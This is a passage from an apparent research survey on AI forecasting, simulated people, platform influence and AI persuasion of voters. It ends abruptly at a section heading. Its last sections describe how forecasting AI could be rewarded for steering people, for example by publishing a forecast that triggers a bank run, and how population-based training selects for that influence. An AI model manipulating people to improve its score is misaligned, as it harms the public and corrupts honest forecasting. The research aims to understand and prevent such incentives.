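A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told him they thought AI systems still lagged behind the best superforecasters on them. They expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

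Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to intervene. Alexander's example is whether an election result will harm the economy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy before an election is equally likely to be weak or strong. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a weak economy and 40% of the time in a strong one. Whoever governs, the chance of a weak economy a year later is 70% if it was weak before the election and 20% if it was strong. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 53% chance of a weak economy if the opposition wins and about 33% if it loses. Yet keeping the opposition out of power would not protect the economy, because in this example a weak economy makes an opposition victory more likely, but the winner doesn't affect the economy.

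A forecaster can correct for this by making a separate forecast for each possible starting condition, z, and weighting it by how likely that condition is:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) P(z), summed over every z.

In the example, the chance of a weak economy next year is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45% whoever wins. Ten yes-or-no background conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people to forecast, but an AI could do it with little compute. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that affects both the election and the economy, and the answer would not reveal the omission.

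Causal forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute is addressing this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This should show whether AI systems can tell causal questions from conditional ones, but it will be weaker evidence of how well they understand real voters.

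### Copies of individual people

Some researchers try to predict people's responses directly through social simulation. They run many artificial agents, now often language models, to predict how a real population will behave. Some of these agents are digital twins, which are models that use data about one real person to answer questions as that person would.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered surveys on each person's behalf. These agents' best-known score is 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents matched people's answers about 69% of the time, and the study divided this by the roughly 81% of the time that people repeated their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later. The adjustment is reasonable,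 since nobody can reliably predict the answers of a person who keeps changing them. But an agent can also score well by giving the answer that most people give, without knowing anything about the particular person.

In the same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, in which researchers had shown different texts to randomly chosen groups. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was just as high for unpublished experiments, whose results the model could not have seen in training. This is some of the best evidence that AI can predict what an intervention will do. However, the participants read something alone and answered questions straight afterwards. The model also overestimated the size of the effects, and it did much less well on "megastudies", in which researchers compare many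 ways of changing the same attitude or behaviour.

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, predicts people's choices rather than their opinions. They built it by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did, and it also worked on altered versions of some experiments. Many of these tasks resemble choosing between two slot machines, where a player's choice doesn't affect what anyone else does.

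Later tests of digital twins were less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. To score accuracy, they divided the average error by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between people's and twins' answers on each outcome, which is higher when the twins correctly show who would answer high and who would answer low.

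| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers barely improved its accuracy over giving it only facts such as age, income and party. Similarly, in the Fragile Families Challenge, models using thousands of variables predicted little better than a model using four. The personal answers did help the model rank people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate themselves 2 and 4 on feeling a lack of control. Digital twins given only their demographics might both answer 3,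 while twins also given their personal answers might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, largely because they calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that parents should love their children than that taxes should rise, so a model that reproduces this pattern gets a good correlation without any information about the individual. But an advertiser deciding whom to target needs to know how people differ on the same question.

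The twins were also inaccurate about averages, which may be all that someone steering a population cares about. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues say is about as accurate as asking ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A simulation with too few people who hold extreme views could be especially misleading about protests or boycotts, which often start with a small minority.

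Peng and colleagues got mixed results when they tested interventions. The twins showed a strong "default effect", the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. In an earlier study, the same twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people, even though they scored 88% on the kind of ratio that Park and colleagues had used. A high score for matching people's answers is therefore poor evidence that a simulation will respond correctly when someone changes the conditions.

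Most of these figures come from GPT-4.1, which is now old. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the twins' data, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Centaur did worse. Better twins may well be possible, since AI forecasts of events improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, but a more capable general model does not seem to be enough.

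### Predicting an effect and simulating it

A model can correctly predict how people usually respond to an intervention and still simulate their responses badly. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with REFLEX, a benchmark of 30 experiments drawn from classic studies of people, on subjects such as bargaining, voting, punishment and the spread of information. They tested eight language models in two ways. In the first, the model read a description of an experiment and predicted whether the intervention would raise or lower the outcome. In the second, the model played all the participants over several rounds, with each participant seeing only what was visible from their own position, and the researchers compared the simulated outcomes with and without the intervention.

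GLM-5.3, the best of the eight models, predicted the right direction for an effect 92% of the time and the wrong one 7% of the time. When it simulated the effects instead, the results went in the right direction 66% of the time and the wrong one 21% of the time, and otherwise showed no effect. Subtracting the wrong share from the right share gives net scores of 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation, where a coin toss would score about zero. All eight models did worse at simulation than at prediction, and the lowest simulation score was 0.140.

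The higher score probably overstates how well a model could predict the effect of something new. The studies are classics, so the models may have reproduced results from their training data instead of predicting them. REFLEX also scores only the direction of an effect. A government that wants to cut car use by a tenth needs to know whether a charge will cut it by 2% or 20%, but REFLEX would count either prediction as correct. On the other hand, Zheng and colleagues did not test the strongest American models, which might have simulated people better.

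More information and bigger simulated groups did not clearly help. When Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3's agents its own prediction of the result, the score rose only to 0.520, an increase that could be chance. Paraphrasing the instruction that assigned the agents their role had a larger effect, producing scores from 0.220 to 0.593. Someone who already knows an experiment's result can choose the wording that reproduces it, but someone planning a new intervention has no result to compare with.

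The models were worst at simulating networks and communication, where their average score was 0.011. Their simulations of what happens when people pass information to one another were wrong almost as often as they were right. The same models scored 0.596 when they simply predicted the direction of those effects. In social psychology, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.508 for simulation and 0.521 for prediction. The weakness in networks matters more for steering, because most attempts to steer a society would depend on people talking to one another.

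### Why simulated effects go wrong

A simulation can be wrong because its agents understand a situation as people do but act differently. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an incentive that raises the share of people who think cooperating is in their interest from 25% to 75%. If people cooperate only when they think it is, cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. But a language model trained to be helpful might cooperate every time, so the simulated effect would be zero even if its agents had exactly the right beliefs.

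Errors can also compound as agents respond to each other. In an extreme case the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, 100 people are in a square. The first will riot alone, the second will join if one other person is rioting, the third if two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If a simulation gets 99 of these people exactly right but has the second wait for two rioters instead of one, nobody joins the first person, and the simulation predicts one rioter instead of 100.

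Smaller errors also build up over a chain of responses. Suppose each step independently has a 90% chance of preserving the direction of an effect and a 10% chance of reversing it. The net score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 after one step, but 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, after four. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the experiments into four levels, from those where the intervention affects a single action directly to those where it works through people's expectations of each other or across generations. The further along this scale an experiment was, the less often the simulations got the direction right. There were only 30 experiments, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

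A third difficulty is the reduced-form problem again. A language model learns from records of past behaviour, and an intervention may create conditions that no record describes. The model could reason about how people would respond, as an economist might, but someone would still have to measure the effect to find out whether that reasoning was right.

### What companies sell and what tests have found

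Investors have put large sums into simulated people. According to Peng and colleagues, Simile, a start-up that builds on Park's research, raised $100 million, and Aaru, another company in the field, raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. These investments reflect what investors expect, but everyone else has less evidence to go on. The data behind Park's 85% are not public, so outsiders cannot check how closely the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

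Campaigns can use the same technique to question synthetic voters instead of real ones. Peng and colleagues did not test Simile's or Aaru's products, but their results are a reason for caution. Their twins ranked people less accurately on political outcomes than on most others, and were less accurate for people with low incomes, little education or strong political views. The twins were also more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare, so a party that relied on them could overestimate support for such a tax. In a referendum where voters split evenly, an error of 0.35 standard deviations would be nearly 18 percentage points, compared with a margin of error of about three points for an ordinary poll of a thousand people.

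A company could reduce these errors by adjusting its simulation until it matched real polls. The simulation might then forecast the next poll quite well, but the Lucas critique would still apply to its predictions of how voters would respond if a candidate changed her position on immigration.

Companies that forecast events make bolder claims and have better evidence for them. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them but said the second result could be luck. Founders whose systems lose money also have less reason to discuss them at a conference.

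*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes a journalist's more open test of a company called Samaya. Its AI forecast companies' quarterly earnings better than Wall Street analysts 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good and the results independent, the AI would do at least this well about once in 80,000 tries. Companies share the same economy, so the results weren't fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

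Earnings forecasts also show how successful forecasts could change the outcomes they predict. Roberts notes that many chief executives' careers depend on meeting quarterly targets. Executives who know what analysts expect can bring a sale forward or delay spending to reach the figure. At present they have little reason to aim for Samaya's number. If investors began to treat it as the target, executives would adjust to it, and its accuracy would come partly from its influence over them.

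### What a steerer can use

AI is now good at forecasting what will happen if nobody acts on the forecast, and it can often predict which way people will lean after reading a short message. The first ability helps an AI trying to steer a society find close elections, and the second helps it decide what to say, even if its predictions are poor.

Suppose a campaign has 100 possible messages whose true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point around an average of zero. If the campaign could measure every effect perfectly, the best message would typically gain about 2.5 points. If it chooses the message with the highest predicted effect, it can expect to gain about

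r × 2.5 points,

where r is the correlation between predicted and true effects. With r at 0.85, the gain is about 2.1 points. With r at only 0.3 it is still 0.75 points, compared with zero for a message chosen at random. The campaign could do better by using the predictions to pick ten messages and then trying those on real people.

Trials are much less help when the action is large, can happen only once or works through people's responses to one another. A government can test ten letters about water use on a few thousand households, but it can't test how a whole country would respond to the collapse of its largest bank or a change in how it elects its parliament. A small trial would also miss most of the effect of a rumour, because that effect depends on how many other people have heard it. An AI steering a society through events like these would have to forecast long chains of reactions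 to unfamiliar conditions. In the REFLEX tests, simulation became less reliable as the chains grew longer.

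## How far platforms and persuasive AI can move people

A forecast steers nobody until someone acts on it, so an AI's control over a society depends partly on how much its actions can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this for the operator of an online service:

P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over every user u.

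N is the number of users, z(u) is a user's behaviour under the present algorithm, such as how many minutes of news she watches a day, and z_f(u) is what that behaviour would be if the operator switched to algorithm f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. An operator's performative power is therefore the average change in users' behaviour under the available algorithm that would change it most.

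Suppose four viewers watch 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes of news a day, and would watch 10, 30, 30 and 20 minutes under a new ranking. Their viewing changes by 0, 10, 0 and 20 minutes, an average of 7.5. But average viewing falls by 2.5 minutes, because one viewer's increase offsets part of another's decrease. An operator can therefore have a lot of performative power but be unable to push a whole population in one direction. The average also includes people the change doesn't affect, so an AI that moves 5% of a population by ten points and nobody else has a power of half a point.

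An operator with little performative power gains little by trying to steer. Hardt and colleagues proved that

PR(ordinary) ≤ PR(best) + 4LP,

where PR is performative risk, a model's average loss on the data its own use produces, and L is how quickly the loss can change as the data change. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, a model trained on existing data comes within 0.04 of the lowest loss that any model could achieve. If P is zero, ordinary prediction is the best the operator can do. But a large P does not guarantee any gain from steering, because the operator may not want any of the changes it can cause.

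Competition reduces performative power to zero in the model of two identical services, but only if neither firm can run at a loss. A government or company willing to lose money could offer people better terms than its rival and so change what they do. In a related model, Hardt and colleagues show that firms that collude, perhaps because the same investors own them, together have as much power as a monopoly.

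### Moving a search result down one place

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the performative power of Google's search engine without Google's help. They wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which could change search result pages before users saw them. They recruited 85 people personally and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months, nearly all of them on Google. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide advertisements or shopping boxes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice.

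Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. In the 3.2% of cases where Google would normally show a shopping box, clicks fell by 66% when the result moved down one place and also competed with advertisements and shopping boxes.

Under every arrangement, the result placed first got the most clicks on average. The rankings were therefore close to performatively stable, and an operator that judged them only by clicks would tend to see its own choices confirmed. Relevance still mattered, because Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were placed first.

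The researchers considered the case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. In their example, a rival site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors come while the site is among the top two results. If Google can take away 53% of the clicks in those positions, it can redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

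Losing those clicks is the whole harm to a shop, but someone trying to steer a society needs more than clicks, which show only that a person opened a page, not that she believed it. Someone who wants a train timetable will probably click whichever of two good sites comes first, and her opinions will stay the same. Powermeter also treated each search as independent, so it could not show whether a changed ranking affected what people thought or did later.

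In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether search rankings can change votes, in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20% or more. However, many participants were Americans choosing between Australian politicians they knew little about, which makes persuasion much easier.

### Why a platform may not know its own power

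A video platform has records of what it recommended and what people watched, but these may not reveal how much the recommendations changed people's viewing. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, call this effect the steerability of consumption:

S(u, u′) = E[x | do(u′)] − E[x | do(u)].

This is how much average consumption, x, changes if the platform takes action u′ instead of u.

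Suppose a platform recommends cooking videos to people who already watch them. To separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of existing habits, an analyst has to compare people who have the same history but got different recommendations. If the algorithm always recommends the same videos to people with the same history, this comparison is impossible, however many users the platform has.

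Companies usually solve this problem by trying different recommendations on randomly chosen users. Cheng and colleagues note that such experiments can be unethical, expensive or technically difficult, and that outside investigators may be unable to run them. They prove that records can be enough without an experiment if outside events change what people watch and the algorithm responds to those changes.

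For example, one viewer might have watched many videos about Bitcoin last week because it was in the news. This week she watches the same videos as another viewer, but her recommendations differ from his because they still partly reflect what she watched last week. If such pairs then differ on average in what they watch next week, the recommendations caused the difference. In general, the method needs outside events in at least two periods. It also assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations, which may be wrong for people with long-standing interests.

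Even a platform that experiments freely learns only about the algorithms it tries. Performative power is a maximum over every algorithm the platform could use, so each experiment gives only a lower bound on it.

### Accurate warnings that changed little

Knowing what will happen to individuals may not help anyone change it. Wisconsin's public schools use an early-warning system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out. In 2023 Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated it with nearly ten years of data and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. To estimate its effect on graduation, they compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff, who were otherwise much alike. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no benefit.

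They also argued that schools could target help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts, because dropping out depended so heavily on where pupils went to school. Better predictions about individuals would therefore have added little. The schools probably lacked an effective enough way to help the pupils they had identified.

### Conversations that change opinions

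An AI can influence people more directly by persuading them in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. When they contacted participants in one experiment a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

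The researchers also tested whether better forecasts make an AI more persuasive. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the model predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way, a small version of steering by search, added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Giving the AI information about the person added 0.4 points on average, and no method of using that information added more than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. In these experiments, the AI's general skill at arguing mattered more than its ability to predict a particular person.

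The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and those claims were less reliable. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making so many claims.

Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the American experiment had more than 2,300 participants and a conversation moved support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland,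 where voting intentions differed by roughly 6 to 10 points between people whose chatbots supported opposing candidates. In a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effect on support exceeded 10 points.

More than a month later, about a third of the change in Americans' candidate preferences remained. Lin and colleagues got this figure by relating each person's change at the follow-up to their change right after the conversation. When they compared the two groups again, the difference in preferences was too small to distinguish from chance, but people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 points more likely to say they would vote for her.

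The researchers had instructed the chatbots to be truthful, but those that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Factual claims seemed to help persuade people. In Canada, conversations with a chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre increased the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts.

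### Better than experts, but not for long

AI has since become more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than that. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

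The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters coached with examples of its replies. People were poor at detecting falsehoods, and whether they thought a persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

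In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect that lasts for most of a year.

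Someone trying to steer a society may care more about what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

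The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies tested in the second experiment. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, while the signatures it gained came mostly from existing supporters. A campaign that chose messages by their effect on opinion polls could therefore pick ones that are poor at getting supporters to act. Signing a petition is easy, so these results may not apply to harder or riskier actions.

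### Smaller effects in real campaigns

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on campaigning and concluded that the best estimate of its effect on candidate choice in American general elections was zero. These figures are far below the 9.4 points from the British policy experiments, partly because most people have firmer views about presidential candidates than about individual policies. Even in an experiment, AI moved American voters by only 2 to 3 points, so the comparison with the British figure exaggerates the difference between experiments and real life.

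The setting probably matters too. The British participants were paid to take part, and they gave their answers straight after the conversation. In a campaign, people can ignore a chatbot or hear the other side. However, participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). An AI that hid its purpose might meet less resistance.

In an early example of a small effect on a huge number of people, Facebook showed reminders to vote to about 60 million Americans on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Robert Bond and colleagues found that people whose reminder included photographs of friends who had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. The researchers estimated that the reminders produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly because people influenced their friends.

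Before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook's owner, Meta, let academics run larger experiments on its platforms. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 people and paid some of them to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, which had almost no effect on turnout or polarisation. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance.

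Meta could therefore change what people saw and how long they stayed much more easily than it could change their politics. But none of these experiments was designed to push people towards a candidate, so they don't show how far a platform could move voters if it tried. They also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they would have missed effects that appear only when everybody's feed changes. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that during the feed experiment Meta had temporarily changed its normal ranking to reduce unreliable news, which makes the comparison with the newest-first feed harder to interpret.

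### From one conversation to an election

A simple calculation connects an effect on individuals to an election result:

shift in the margin = share of voters reached × effect per person × share persisting.

Two of these numbers come from the American election experiment. People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot, and 2.22 points less likely to say they would vote for Trump. Harris's margin over Trump was therefore 5.28 points higher in the first group. If each chatbot caused half of this difference, one conversation shifts the margin by 2.64 points among the people who have it. Suppose 34% of the effect remains a month later, as it did for candidate preferences.

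Trump won Wisconsin by 0.86 points in 2024. If a campaign for Harris had persuaded 10% of the state's voters to have such a conversation a month before the election, the margin would have shifted by 0.1 × 2.64 × 0.34, or about 0.09 points. That is roughly a tenth of what she needed. The same calculation gives the share of voters that the losing side would have had to reach in three close presidential contests:

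| Contest | Margin (points) | Reached a month before | Reached on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2024 | 0.86 | 96% | 33% |
| Georgia, 2020 | 0.24 | 27% | 9% |
| Florida, 2000 | 0.009 | 1% | 0.3% |

About 20,000 conversations on the last day would have been enough in Florida, but the campaign would have needed more than a million in Wisconsin. An AI could hold a million conversations in a day, but finding a million willing voters would be hard.

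The calculation assumes that people vote as they say they will, that the other side does not respond, and that the people reached are as easy to persuade as those in the experiment. The last assumption may overstate the effect, because people who like discussing politics with a chatbot may already have firm opinions. But the effect per person could be larger, as it was in Canada and Poland.

The share of voters reached is the least known of the three factors. Large experiments have measured effects and how long they last, though mostly on paid volunteers, and researchers know much less about how many people would talk politics with an AI at length without being paid. A campaign that has to recruit people might reach fewer than one voter in a hundred, while a company with a popular assistant might reach a large part of the electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle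 to changing people's behaviour may be getting their attention rather than choosing the right technique. They also note, in their study of expert persuaders, that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

An assistant that people use every week could also renew its influence before it fades completely. Suppose each monthly conversation shifts the margin by 2.64 points among participants, and 34% of the accumulated effect remains a month later. If the effects add up, the shift right after each conversation approaches 2.64 / (1 − 0.34), or 4 points. These experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up this way, and people might tire of the arguments or start to distrust the assistant.

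Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. The company behind a popular assistant could check its records to see how many of its users discuss politics, but outsiders would need their own way to measure this, as the Powermeter researchers did for search.

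## Whether an AI trained only to forecast would have reason to steer

An AI might influence people even if nobody asked it to. If its developers reward it only for accurate forecasts, and its forecasts affect what people do, it may score better by making people more predictable. Whether it would learn to do this depends on how the developers score and train it.

Developers usually score forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster that reports the probability it believes. The usual rule for yes-or-no events is squared error. If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

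q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

On the right, q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. A forecaster that can't affect q can reduce only the inaccuracy, so its best forecast is p = q. If it can affect q, it can also improve its score by making the event more predictable. The theory normally excludes this case by assuming that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy listed this assumption in 1956.

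### A run that a forecast can cause

Suppose a trusted AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes 60% or less, most customers stay calm and the chance is 30%. If it publishes more than 60%, they panic and the chance is 98%. Forecasts of 30% and 98% would both be accurate. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the second. An AI that chose forecasts only to minimize this error would publish 98% and cause the panic.

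Squared error rewards certainty here, whether or not the outcome is a disaster. If the two forecasts that came true were 2% and 70%, the same AI would choose 2% and calm the customers. People would get the outcome they wanted only if it was the more predictable one.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a published forecast of a bank run would be accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%. Under squared error, however, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, although a run then follows only about 95% of the time. The AI gives up some accuracy to make a run more likely, because the more predictable outcome improves its score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

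This can happen even if only one forecast would come true, as with the lender whose lowest-error predictions exaggerated the difference between its customers. The exaggeration can be extreme when people respond more strongly to the forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance when the forecast is 60%, and each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the chance. The best-scoring forecast is then 100%, even though the event would happen only 80% of the time.

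Oesterheld and colleagues proved limits on such errors. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the chance it produces is at most

α × |p − ½|,

where α is the most that the chance can move for each unit of change in the forecast. If α is 0.1, the gap can't exceed five percentage points. For a bot in a forecasting contest that hardly anyone reads, α is close to zero and squared error works almost as intended.

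For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows an upper limit on α can build a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as she likes. The rule would have to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and warn that an AI trained this way might forecast badly near one half. They also proved that no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes, as in an election with three candidates. Even when a special rule works, the AI still prefers some forecasts that would come true over others.

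### What training selects for

These results describe a forecaster that considers the effects of every possible forecast and picks the one with the best score, but training may not produce such a forecaster. In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", an intern worries that a forecasting machine will have to choose between several self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what happened, without searching for answers that have useful effects.

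An AI that is repeatedly retrained on what happens after its forecasts could still cause a bank run. If it first forecasts a 50% chance of a run, customers stay calm, and retraining moves the forecast to 30%. If it learned from a banking crisis and starts at 70%, they panic, and retraining moves the forecast to 98%. The AI doesn't prefer the forecast it settles on in either case, because each update treats the outcome as given. An unintended run harms customers just as much, but the AI's owner could prevent it by changing the starting forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues think such training methods are probably safer, because the forecasts are honest and the AI doesn't choose between them to serve a goal.

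Other training methods can select for influence even if the model has no representation of its own influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with a simple program that repeatedly predicted two random numbers. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other in the next round. A program could therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now. Ordinary training, which corrects each error separately, almost never produced this strategy. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned the strategy, because learners that happened to use it had lower error and were more likely to be copied.

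Rewarding a learner only for its immediate results was not a reliable safeguard. In another test, a program played a game in which cooperating lost it points in the current round but gained it points in the next. When trained with one standard method that counted only the current round's points, the program still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it learned to associate cooperating with the points it had earned by cooperating in the previous round.

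Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and affected which readers stayed. Learners trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but they also changed the readers faster. The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited the next one to arrive instead of itself. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The researchers designed all these environments to reward influence, so the results show how selection for influence can arise, but not how common it is in real systems.

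Later researchers treated influence as something a forecaster should use. Retraining can stop at a stable model that is far from optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore proposed a method that first estimates how the data change in response to different models, then picks the model with the lowest error after that change. In one example, the model forecasts an election margin, and a large predicted margin discourages people from voting. A developer who used this method only to improve accuracy would still be building a forecaster that steers.

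A model that sought influence on purpose would have to understand that its forecasts affect people and aim for a particular result. That result might be a better score, or something unrelated that it had learned to pursue during training, such as a high price for some company's shares. Krueger's programs were far too simple to show whether training for accuracy produces such a model.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

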